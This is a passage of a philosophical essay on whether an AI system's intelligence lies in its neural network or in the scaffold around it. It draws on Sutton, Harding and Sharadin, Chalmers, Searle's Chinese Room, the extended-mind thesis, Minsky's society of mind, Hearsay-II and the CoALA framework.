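The remaining argument is about the future. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If computing power were fixed, researchers would do best by building in what people know about the problem, but far more computation becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical project lasts. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen remarks that building in expert knowledge is seductive, but that search and learning keep beating it.

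According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the winner of the first ARC puzzle contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for three years. In 2024, test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the puzzle it is trying to solve, reached 53.5%.

Much of what goes into a scaffold is hand-written knowledge. An instruction to make a plan before editing any code helps a model that would otherwise start editing too soon, but may only get in the way of a model that already plans when planning is useful. Boris Cherny's team follows this reasoning when it deletes instructions and code from Claude Code with each new model. On this view, a clever scaffold supplies an ability the model lacks until the next round of training adds it to the network. How often that has happened is an empirical question,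 but the argument has limits even if it happens often.

A forecast that the network will eventually have an ability does not show that the network has it now. A system can depend on its scaffold today even if a later model will make that scaffold unnecessary.

Sutton's distinction between human knowledge and computation is also different from the one between scaffold and network. AlphaCode 2's sampling and filtering of programs is a large-scale search that happens outside the network and gets cheaper as computation does. A hand-picked set of training examples is human knowledge, even though it ends up in the weights. If Sutton is right, hand-written rules should lose out and general-purpose search should do well in both the scaffold and the network.

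Sutton's argument is also hard to combine with Chollet's. OpenAI Five fits Sutton's lesson because it succeeded through a general learning method and an enormous amount of computation, but Chollet cites it as a case of skill without flexibility. Sutton's lesson concerns which methods perform best. A network could outperform every scaffold and still, by Chollet's definition, owe its skill to large amounts of data rather than to intelligence.

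## The case that the answer depends on the question asked

According to the third position, an ability exists only under certain conditions, so "where is the intelligence?" has no answer until someone says which conditions count. Every test of ability sets such conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues switched off outside tools before testing long-term memory, while Trinh and colleagues let a language model work with a deduction engine throughout. The arguments for the system and for the network, by contrast, both treat ability as something that one of them has regardless of conditions.

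### Kevin and the vases

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a man named Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail in a badly lit room, but nobody thinks he loses the ability when the light goes off. Light is an enabling condition, because Kevin needs it to use his ability but it doesn't indicate which vases are genuine. His eyesight and knowledge of Ming glazes are parts of the ability, and if either got worse, he would be a worse judge of vases in any room.

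Other aids are harder to classify. A magnifying glass seems to belong in the same category as the light, since Kevin still has to know what to look for. But a list of the forged vases in the room would let anyone give the right answers. Harding and Sharadin consider a version of Kevin who has memorized which vases are which. This Kevin can't detect forgeries in general, but an auctioneer who handled only those vases could safely employ him.

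### A model with a notepad

Harding and Sharadin hold, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which, over a range of suitable questions, the model's output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They identify a language model with its network and treat everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the procedure that picks each token and any further scaffold.

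Harding and Sharadin suggest that an output counts as an attempt if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. "Trying" in this sense does not imply a will. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but should still answer 57 if asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question will also be right about 23 + 34, but it will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24, so Harding and Sharadin would discard its correct answer before working out how often the model succeeds.

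Suppose a model has to report a shop's stock after thousands of deliveries and sales, too many to fit in its context window. The scaffold provides a notepad, a blank file that the model can write to and read back. The model is right 95 times out of 100 with the notepad and almost never without it. On the conditional analysis, the network has the ability because it only has to succeed under some conditions, and having a notepad is one of them. If the notepad had already contained the correct total, the model could have copied it. Its answer would then have stayed the same if a delivery had been changed from 12 crates to 15, so the success would not have counted.

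The analysis has more trouble with a scaffold that does the bookkeeping itself. Suppose a program reads every delivery note, updates the total and leaves the model to repeat it. The answer changes with the deliveries but not with the wording, so the model passes the test without doing any arithmetic. Falsifying the program's total would reveal the copying, but a model that did the arithmetic itself and kept notes would also be misled if those notes were falsified. AlphaGeometry raises a similar problem. If the deduction engine counts as a background condition, the ability to prove theorems belongs to the language model. But one could just as well treat the language model as the background condition and attribute the ability to the engine.

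Harding and Sharadin accept that behavioural tests may not be enough and that researchers may need to look inside the model. They also say that an especially complex scaffold is best regarded as a change to the architecture, which creates a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be. Their general rule is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations belongs to the model. By this rule, the notepad is part of the model if testers always supply it and a condition if they sometimes take it away. They admit that the choice of boundary is largely conventional.

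A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting more than one score. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on a task unaided, with correct results from earlier steps supplied, and with those results corrupted. In the shop example, the earlier results would be running subtotals. A model that does badly unaided but well with correct subtotals can do the last step but not the bookkeeping before it. If false subtotals push its score below the unaided one, it relies too heavily on the subtotals it is given.

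### Which conditions are normal

If a customer's app always includes the notepad, the product they bought can keep track of stock. If the app has no notepad, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its generic ability but lacks the ability as deployed. They make the same distinction for a content filter that blocks every harmful output of some kind. The model and filter together can't produce such output, but the model still can, much as a person is still able to break a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap.

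The result of comparing two models also depends on the conditions chosen. Using the same prompt and scaffold for both may handicap one more than the other, even though it seems fair. Harding and Sharadin therefore recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and says that the two tests address different questions.

Scaffolds can also help in different ways. According to Harding and Sharadin, showing a model a few solved examples can get it to attempt the right task, while prompting it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Giving examples is like telling Kevin that his job is to find forgeries, not to admire the vases. A notepad is more like step-by-step reasoning, because it improves attempts the model was already making.

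### Beliefs and goals as a test

So far the question has been what the network can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a way to decide whether it would be better to ask about some larger unit. Taking this stance means explaining and predicting what something does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) contrasts a piece of wood, whose behaviour is predictable from its size and weight, with a chainsaw that "doesn't want to start". Shanahan considers such talk harmless as long as everyone understands it is shorthand, and points out that nobody asks a watch to get the time right next time.

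Some philosophers hold that a thing has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain how Goldstein and Lederman use this view to decide what counts as one mind. Goldstein and Lederman look for things whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, and they divide these things no more finely than necessary.

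In a chat session, the best unit is the model in one conversation. The weights are too large a unit because the same weights may be helping one user defend a thesis and another attack it. A single forward pass is too small because it produces probabilities for only one token. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a model as starting with no commitment to particular beliefs. The text in its context then narrows down what a hypothetical author of that text would believe and want.

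If a coding agent keeps files, the unit that holds its beliefs has to include them. Suppose the agent that repaired auth.ts wrote in its memory file that the tests need a database running. The next day, in a new conversation, it starts the database before it runs the tests. The weights haven't changed and the old conversation is gone, so the belief that predicts this action belongs to the model together with its scaffold and files. If someone changed the note to name the wrong database, the agent would probably start the wrong one, as a person with a false belief would.

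Goals can be attributed to it in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An agent that keeps editing code until the tests pass fits this description. The paper considers several theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them allow "language agents" to have both.

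A group of agents may be one unit for attributing goals and several for attributing beliefs. Suppose a root agent asks three subagents to find out why a website is slow. We can predict much of what they all do by attributing that goal to the group. But if one subagent discovers that the database is down and hasn't yet reported it, the others will keep querying it. If we assumed that the whole group knew about the outage, we would predict their behaviour wrongly until the message arrived. The group is therefore the best unit for predicting what the final report will be about, but to predict a subagent's next command, we should look at that subagent and its own context.

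These predictions depend on the beliefs being stable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals do, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Predictive success can also identify which thing is acting without measuring its intelligence, because even a very simple machine can have predictable goals.

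### What Chalmers thinks we are talking to

Chalmers uses a weaker version of this test. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that a system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a Roomba with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment and a quasi-desire to cross it. He asks what has the quasi-beliefs that people encounter in a conversation with a language model.

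His candidates include the model, a running instance of it and the thread of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he requires the right candidate to actually process what the user writes and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be coherent, have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single unified system.

Chalmers rejects the model, meaning the function that the weights and architecture define. It is abstract and need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. A physical instance, meaning hardware running the model, does run and change. But a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and the same hardware serves many users at once.

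A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real thing that a customer can use even though many computers implement it together. Some products pose a difficulty for this view because they switch between a fast model and a reasoning model during a conversation, while the user seems to go on talking to the same thing.

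Chalmers therefore chooses the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversational history as its own context. He compares this link to memory. Like many philosophers of personal identity, he is more sympathetic to psychological than to physical accounts of what makes someone the same person over time.

Beckmann and Butlin think the thread puts too much weight on the transcript. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens. In one experiment, a Claude model had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. If a different model took over after the opening words "His hunger", it would receive those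 words but not the stored results, and might end with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model produces a new mind, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any of these candidates lasts through a conversation. He compares successive runs of a model to a series of doctors who read the same patient's notes but are still different doctors. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the doctors also have different brains and other experiences, whereas successive runs share the same weights and have only the text to go on. This reply seems fair when the model stays the same and receives the whole history. Chalmers's definition is harder to apply after compaction, when the next call receives only a summary.

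Chalmers's answer differs from Harding and Sharadin's, but they don't disagree, because they are asking different questions. Harding and Sharadin ask what a claim such as "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" is about. People who make such claims mean every copy of GPT-4, so the network is a sensible answer. Chalmers asks what replied to a particular user, and an abstract function can't reply to anyone. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single answer that is clearly correct.

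### Measuring stability

An opponent could say that making the answer depend on the question evades the dispute. General intelligence is supposed to carry over from one setting to another, and someone who could reason only in one office with one set of notes would not have much of it. An account that makes every answer relative to conditions seems to leave out this generality.

The objection has some force against the conditional analysis, which requires only one favourable set of conditions. Other definitions require more. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the questions and prompts change slightly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across structured evaluation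 conditions. It treats a single failure as weak evidence, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or software that misread the answer.

The same approach works for scaffolds. Suppose researchers run two models in five scaffolds. Model A scores 95% in one of them and 30%, 30%, 25% and 20% in the others. Model B scores between 58% and 62% in all five and averages 60%. When each model is run in its best scaffold, A scores far higher. But A averages only 40% across the five, and its high score depends on a single scaffold, so B's network is the better candidate for general ability. Researchers can also run many models in one scaffold. If weak and strong models all do well there and badly elsewhere, the scaffold accounts for much of their success.

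Someone still has to choose the scaffolds. Rewording an instruction is a small change, but deleting a model's reasoning after every step is a large one, and a network that fails under the large change may still be stable in the relevant sense. Human abilities have similar limits, since nobody expects a person to reason well after a week without sleep. Anyone who makes a claim of general intelligence therefore has to state the range of conditions it covers.

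Performing consistently across scaffolds is also different from handling a wide range of tasks. A product with a fixed scaffold might handle many kinds of unfamiliar work even if its network did badly in every other scaffold. The product would then have general ability under the conditions in which people use it, but the network on its own would not.

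## The Chinese Room, the systems reply and the limits of the analogy

Long before coding agents existed, philosophers argued about whether a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands. The best-known example is John Searle's Chinese Room.

### A man, a rulebook and a hamburger

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it will answer no, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute the claim that such a program literally understands the story, but he didn't object to using programs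 as tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look like squiggles to him. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape and handing certain ones back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program, and the characters he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and nobody outside could tell that he understands only the English ones.

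In the Chinese case, Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't know what the story is about. He concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument is about understanding rather than performance. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean skill at tasks could accept the whole argument and still call the room intelligent. The argument is a problem only for people who think intelligence includes knowing what one's words are about.

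### The whole room, or someone else in it

The systems reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand the program it runs.

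Searle found it hard to believe that "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" could understand what the person did not. To argue against it, he imagined that the man memorized the rules and the characters, did all the work in his head, and left the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which word means hamburger. Searle reasoned that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

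Some of Searle's opponents answered that the memorized program is a separate subsystem that understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle replied that the only reason to believe this is that the subsystem gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show understanding. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand things too. The stomach is a weak comparison, because people can hold a conversation through the room but not through a stomach.

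Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, attacks the argument's logic, not its conclusion. In his example, Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, but it doesn't follow that the company he works for never has. In the same way, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to. Copeland adds that this doesn't show the system does understand, and he thinks Schank's program did not.

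The memorized version needs a further premise, that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle. His counterexample is a man whose kidnappers imprint on a small area of his brain a program that proves theorems in a branch of logic he has never learned. The man watches the proofs appear on a screen and doesn't understand them, so a part of him can do what he can't. Searle could insist that the man is proving theorems without knowing it, but then the man in the room might understand Chinese without knowing it. The example is most convincing for proving theorems, which a machine can plainly do. Searle would deny that any program imprinted on the brain could understand, so the counterexample shows a gap in his argument but doesn't show that his conclusion is wrong.

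The virtual mind reply holds that running the program may create a new agent, distinct from both the man and the room, and credits any understanding to that agent rather than to the whole room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Cole's argument for this. Suppose people ask the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle, the man in the room. Suppose the room also answers in Korean, with different memories, and the Chinese and Korean speakers each deny knowing the other's language. Any understanding here seems to belong to two agents, and neither can be identical to the one man or the one room. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a person's calculations could produce understanding without that person noticing anything.

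Applied to a language model, the virtual mind reply would attribute any understanding to a virtual mind distinct from both the network and the scaffolded system, much like Chalmers's virtual entity tied to one conversation. But Cole's argument is only about whose understanding it would be if there were any. Characters in a video game can also have different memories and personalities, and that doesn't show that any of them understands anything.

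### Block's machine that looks everything up

Searle's argument applies to every program. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a single program that gives perfect answers without being intelligent, but he left open whether other programs could be intelligent. He was arguing against the view, inspired by the Turing Test, that anything able to reply sensibly to any typed message is intelligent. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

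Block imagines a large, well-funded team that lists every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth. The machine could keep this up for the full hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

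He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The process doesn't have to be human, and he is willing to call Martians with a very different psychology intelligent. But it needs a certain "richness", which he admits he can't define.

Block's memorizing machine could never exist in practice. On a rough estimate he considers, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so a conversation of 100 sentences would have 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence fails if an exception is even logically possible. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper that concludes no memorizing machine could pass the Turing Test. Block and the paper can both be right. If lookup tables can't pass, then passing is good evidence that a real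 machine is doing something better, even though intelligence doesn't consist in passing. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's diagnosis and argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

Another of Block's examples is closer to a scaffold. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves to the other. He plays brilliantly, but the grandmasters come up with all the moves. A scaffold that passes text between a user and a model is much like Jones. It does a little more when it runs tests or shortens a history, but following a fixed rule for when to do these things takes very little processing.

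Block's reason for denying intelligence to such a machine also differs from the argument that a scaffold contains only its programmer's cleverness. He says his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers. But a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right even though people built it. By this standard, most scaffolds lack intelligence because they do too little, regardless of who wrote them. A network that recites a memorized solution doesn't show intelligence either, but one that repairs code it has never seen must be doing more than reciting.

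### The room and the scaffold, part by part

Searle was writing about single programs, so comparing his room with a scaffolded system extends his example beyond what he claimed. If we match the parts by what they do, the model does not correspond to the man in the room. The more obvious comparison makes the model the man because it sits in the middle while the scaffold passes messages and keeps the records.

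| In the room | What it does | Nearest match in a scaffolded system |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | Determines the answer to each question | The network's weights |
| Man | Carries out instructions without knowing what they are about | The scaffold |
| Scratch paper | Holds intermediate results | The context window, logs and memory files |
| Script about restaurants | Supplies background facts | Mostly the weights, plus any files the scaffold retrieves |
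| People outside | Ask the questions and interpret the answers | Users |

The man in the Chinese Room corresponds only loosely to a scaffold. He works through the rulebook line by line, whereas a scaffold only controls when the model is called, and computer chips do the arithmetic. The scaffold also contributes some instructions of its own. The more obvious comparison is between the man and the model, but they differ mainly in how much they know. The man knows nothing about Chinese, and whatever knowledge the room has is in his equipment, whereas in a coding agent the network holds most of the knowledge about code and the equipment runs commands with no information about what they are for.

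This weakens the reason for attributing understanding to the whole system. In the room, neither the man nor the rulebook is a plausible candidate, since the man doesn't know Chinese and the rulebook does nothing on its own. If anything understands Chinese, it has to be the combination, or some new agent that the combination creates. A coding agent already contains one plausible candidate, its network. We might still say that the agent understands the bug in auth.ts, but we could mean only that its network does, just as we might say a company speaks Korean because one employee does.

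For some facts, though, the whole system has something that no part has alone. When the tests in auth.ts fail, the scaffold holds a result that only the network can interpret, and the network doesn't have that result until the scaffold passes it on. The network supplies almost all the knowledge of what a failing test is and how to fix it, so combining the two adds a particular fact but little general understanding.

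Copeland's point applies to both the scaffold and the network. Neither the scaffold's lack of understanding nor the network's inability to fix the bug without test results shows that the whole system lacks understanding. But showing that the whole understands more than the network does requires identifying what the combination adds. The systems reply is only that a whole can have abilities its parts lack, and many wholes have no such abilities.

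Searle would not be impressed, either, that the test results come from the outside world, although Shanahan's distinction between a network and a system that can check its claims depends on this. Searle considered putting the room inside a robot with a television camera. He said the camera's signals would reach the man as more Chinese characters, and the man wouldn't know they came from a camera. Test results likewise reach the network as more tokens.

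It is also hard to use the room to choose between the network and the system, because the network is itself a kind of room. Given enough time and paper, a person could do all its arithmetic by hand without understanding the output. Searle later described a version for neural networks, the Chinese gym, in which a hall full of English speakers act as the network's units. Copeland imagines them passing each other green and red tokens. None of them learns Chinese, but Copeland again says that nothing follows from this about the gym as a whole.

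If Searle is right, neither the network nor the scaffolded system understands anything, so a defender of the network can't use his argument against the scaffold alone. If the systems reply is right, a whole can understand what its parts do not, but the network is also a whole made of parts. The reply doesn't determine where the system ends. The system could be the network alone, the network and its scaffold, or both of these and the user who reads the answers.

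### Otto's notebook and an agent's memory file

Another argument for counting outside equipment starts with something that already has a mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) propose what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily call part of thinking if it happened in the head. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. This takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 to turn the shape in the imagination.

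Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

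Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a convincing case. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he accepts what he reads without question. The information is also there because he accepted it in the past, though they doubt that this feature is essential.

A coding agent's memory file might contain a note that the auth.ts tests need a database running. The note meets the first two conditions well if it is near enough to the top of the file for the scaffold to load it automatically, and less well if it is further down. It meets the third if the agent simply starts the database, and less clearly if the agent first checks whether the note is still true. It meets the fourth if the agent wrote it after seeing the tests fail, but not if the user added it. A short file of the agent's own notes therefore meets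 the conditions nearly as well as Otto's notebook. A large archive that the agent occasionally searches is more like the internet, which Clark and Chalmers expect to fail several of these conditions for most people.

Wheeler quotes a version of the principle that Clark published in 2008, under which an outside thing is part of the thinking "for that time". Even a file that the agent reads only once could then be part of solving one problem without being part of what the agent believes the rest of the week.

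Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, accept that thinking could extend beyond the body but argue that nobody has shown that it does. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they put their objection as a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it, and that what matters is the kind of process going on inside the thing. Shapiro (2009), reviewing their book in *F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, writes that a shovel helps him dig a hole he might otherwise be unable to dig, but his muscles don't extend into the shovel.

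On this view, the memory file is only a tool. It stores text, and nothing happens in it between sessions. The network reads the note, connects it to the task and selects the next action.

The objection is strongest against arguments that rely on connection alone. Aizawa (2012), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, grants that most people recognize the simplest arguments of this kind as fallacious, but thinks supporters of extended thinking underestimate how often they still appear. The argument about Otto also relies on a similarity between his notebook and Inga's memory. The notebook explains his actions in the same way that memory explains hers, and her memory of the address also sits unused until she needs it. To answer this argument, critics have to show that human memory differs in a way that matters. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, tries to, arguing that people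 reconstruct and regulate their memories while a notebook does neither. A memory file is like the notebook in this respect. If the project stops using a database, an old note about it stays in the file until the model or a person changes it.

Adams and Aizawa's book distinguishes an extended cognitive system from extended cognition, which allows a compromise. A system that thinks can have parts in which no thinking happens. This seems to fit the memory file best. The file helps explain what the agent does, so it is reasonable to count it as part of the system that remembers, but the interpretation of the note happens in the network.

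The systems reply gains nothing even if the file counts as part of a mind. Otto could read, want things and make plans before he opened his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers argue only that his mind extends to include it. If the network understands nothing, the parity principle gives no reason to think that adding a file of notes would produce understanding.

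## Society of mind and other theories that build intelligence from parts

The systems reply says that a whole can have abilities that none of its parts has, but it doesn't explain how the parts produce them. Several theories in AI and psychology address that question. They are relevant here because a scaffolded system, with its model, tools, memory and control loop, is much like the minds they describe.

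### How Minsky's Builder stacks blocks

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky tried to explain intelligence without assuming it. He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which thinks. He called these processes agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents.

Minsky's running example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder is in charge, but all it can do is turn other agents on and off. It turns on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, then Add, again and again, until End detects that the tower is high enough. Add relies on Find to locate a block, Get to pick it up and Put to set it on top. These rely on still simpler agents for seeing, grasping, moving and letting go. Builder itself contains only a few switches and no knowledge of towers. Minsky used the word "agency" for Builder together with everything it controls, seen from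 outside as one thing that builds towers.

Builder also has a rival called Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Both belong to Play, which competes with agents for eating and sleeping. Minsky proposed that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If Builder and Wrecker remain deadlocked, Play weakens and the child goes off to eat, even though no part of the child's mind has compared playing with eating.

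Memory works through what Minsky called K-lines. When the child solves a problem, a K-line attaches to the agents that were active, and activating it later turns them on again. Minsky borrowed a comparison from his student Kenneth Haase. If you cover your hands in red paint before mending a bicycle, every tool you use will have red marks on it, and next time you can pick up the red ones. A K-line therefore records which agents to use and doesn't have to describe what happened.

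Other agents deal with mistakes. Lecture slides from MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015) distinguish suppressors from censors. A suppressor waits until a bad idea occurs, then blocks the action until the mind has found an alternative. A censor acts sooner, on the states of mind that usually lead to the idea. Suppose a child's towers keep falling because she puts large blocks on small ones. A suppressor would stop her hand above the tower, whereas a censor would keep her from considering the large block.

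Minsky also thought that a mind could improve a great deal without any new basic skills. Young children often say there is more water after it is poured from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, while older children say the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the older child judges height and width about as well as before but has gained a new manager. When the agents for height and width disagree, the manager ignores both and relies on the memory that nobody added any water. Minsky named this idea Papert's principle after his colleague Seymour Papert. It is one of the better arguments for taking scaffolds seriously, because much of a scaffold similarly manages skills the model already has.

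The theory grew out of work on a real robot that built with blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes Minsky recalling that he, Papert and their students spent several years writing hundreds of small programs for it and found that none of the methods they tried was good enough when used alone. Vision, for instance, seldom gave the robot a block's shape unless it also had knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. This is good evidence about the hand-written methods of the time but weaker evidence about minds, since a single training method now produces networks that recognize blocks and much else.

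### The blackboard and the global workspace

Minsky's agents mostly switch one another on and off. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program from the 1970s, had a more definite way of sharing information. Lee Erman and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it to answer spoken questions about a collection of documents. One such question was "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

Hearsay-II kept all its guesses about a sentence in a shared store called the blackboard, which had separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Specialist programs called knowledge sources worked on the blackboard and never called each other directly. Each handled one kind of knowledge, such as which syllables make up which words. Each had a condition, which specified which blackboard changes made it relevant, and an action, which added or revised guesses and rated how credible they were. Several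 programs were usually ready at once, so a scheduler estimated how useful each action would be and ran the most promising one. The resulting changes to the blackboard made other programs relevant. For example, if the word "by" looked likely, one program could predict that an author's name came next, and another could check the prediction against the sound. The cycle continued until the system had a good enough reading of the whole sentence or ran out of resources.

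Hearsay-II, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, understood roughly 90% of its test sentences. Harpy, a competing program from the same university, understood about 95%. Its designers had compiled the knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation into one large network of possible utterances, which the program searched instead of using a blackboard.

The psychologist Bernard Baars published his global workspace theory of consciousness in 1988, drawing partly on blackboard systems. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache later helped to develop a neural version, and they summarize both in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work unconsciously and in parallel. Their results compete for entry to a workspace with very little room. The workspace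 broadcasts the winning result to all the processors, and any of them can act on it. A person can report the result because the speech processors receive it too.

In the neural version, information enters the workspace suddenly. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either spreads through much of the brain and sustains itself or dies away. The workspace's small capacity also explains why people concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit. Hearsay-II's blackboard, by contrast, held many competing guesses at once, and its programs competed to run next.

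### Fodor on what modules leave out

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that minds have modules but denied that modules could explain general intelligence. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception and much of language depend on fast, automatic systems that are "encapsulated", meaning they can't use most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system can't use the measurement.

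Fodor thought that deciding what to believe works differently, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant. Whether a tower of blocks will stand could depend on the table, on glue left over from yesterday's project, or on a little brother coming down the hall. A belief also has to fit with the person's other beliefs as a whole. An encapsulated system can't draw on everything the person knows or check a belief against all the others, so Fodor concluded that general reasoning is not modular, and he was pessimistic about explaining it.

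The workspace is a partial answer, since it lets encapsulated processors share their results. But broadcasting a fact doesn't explain how the mind found the right one among everything it knows. Scaffolds have the same problem. A retriever that looks for text resembling a question about towers may miss the note about glue. Once the note is in the context window, though, the network can relate it to anything else there. So in a scaffolded system, the network does most of what Fodor thought no module could do, although the scaffold limits the information it can use.

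### Matching the parts to a language agent

In 2023, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA), a framework that applies ideas like these to systems built around language models. It gives an agent a working memory for the current task and three long-term memories, which store past events (episodic), facts (semantic) and how to do things (procedural). Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to add new content to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. Other actions affect the outside world. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

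The coding agent that repaired auth.ts fits this fairly well. Its context window is working memory, its log is episodic memory, and a note about the project's database is semantic memory. The shared store also allows a comparison with the older designs.

| | Hearsay-II | Global workspace | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store | Blackboard | Workspace | Context window |
| What writes to it | The knowledge source whose turn it is | The processor that wins the competition | The user, the model and the tools, by way of the scaffold |
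| What reads it | Every knowledge source for which it is relevant | All the processors | The model |
| What decides the next step | The scheduler's ratings | The competition for entry | Mostly the model's output, within the scaffold's limits |

Scaffolds also have counterparts to Minsky's agents for dealing with mistakes. A scaffold that refuses a command after the model requests it acts as a suppressor, and one that leaves the tool off the model's list of available tools acts as a censor. A saved routine that the agent runs again on a similar problem is a little like a K-line.

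In CoALA, Sumers and colleagues divide procedural memory between the model's weights and the scaffold's code, since both determine how the agent does things.

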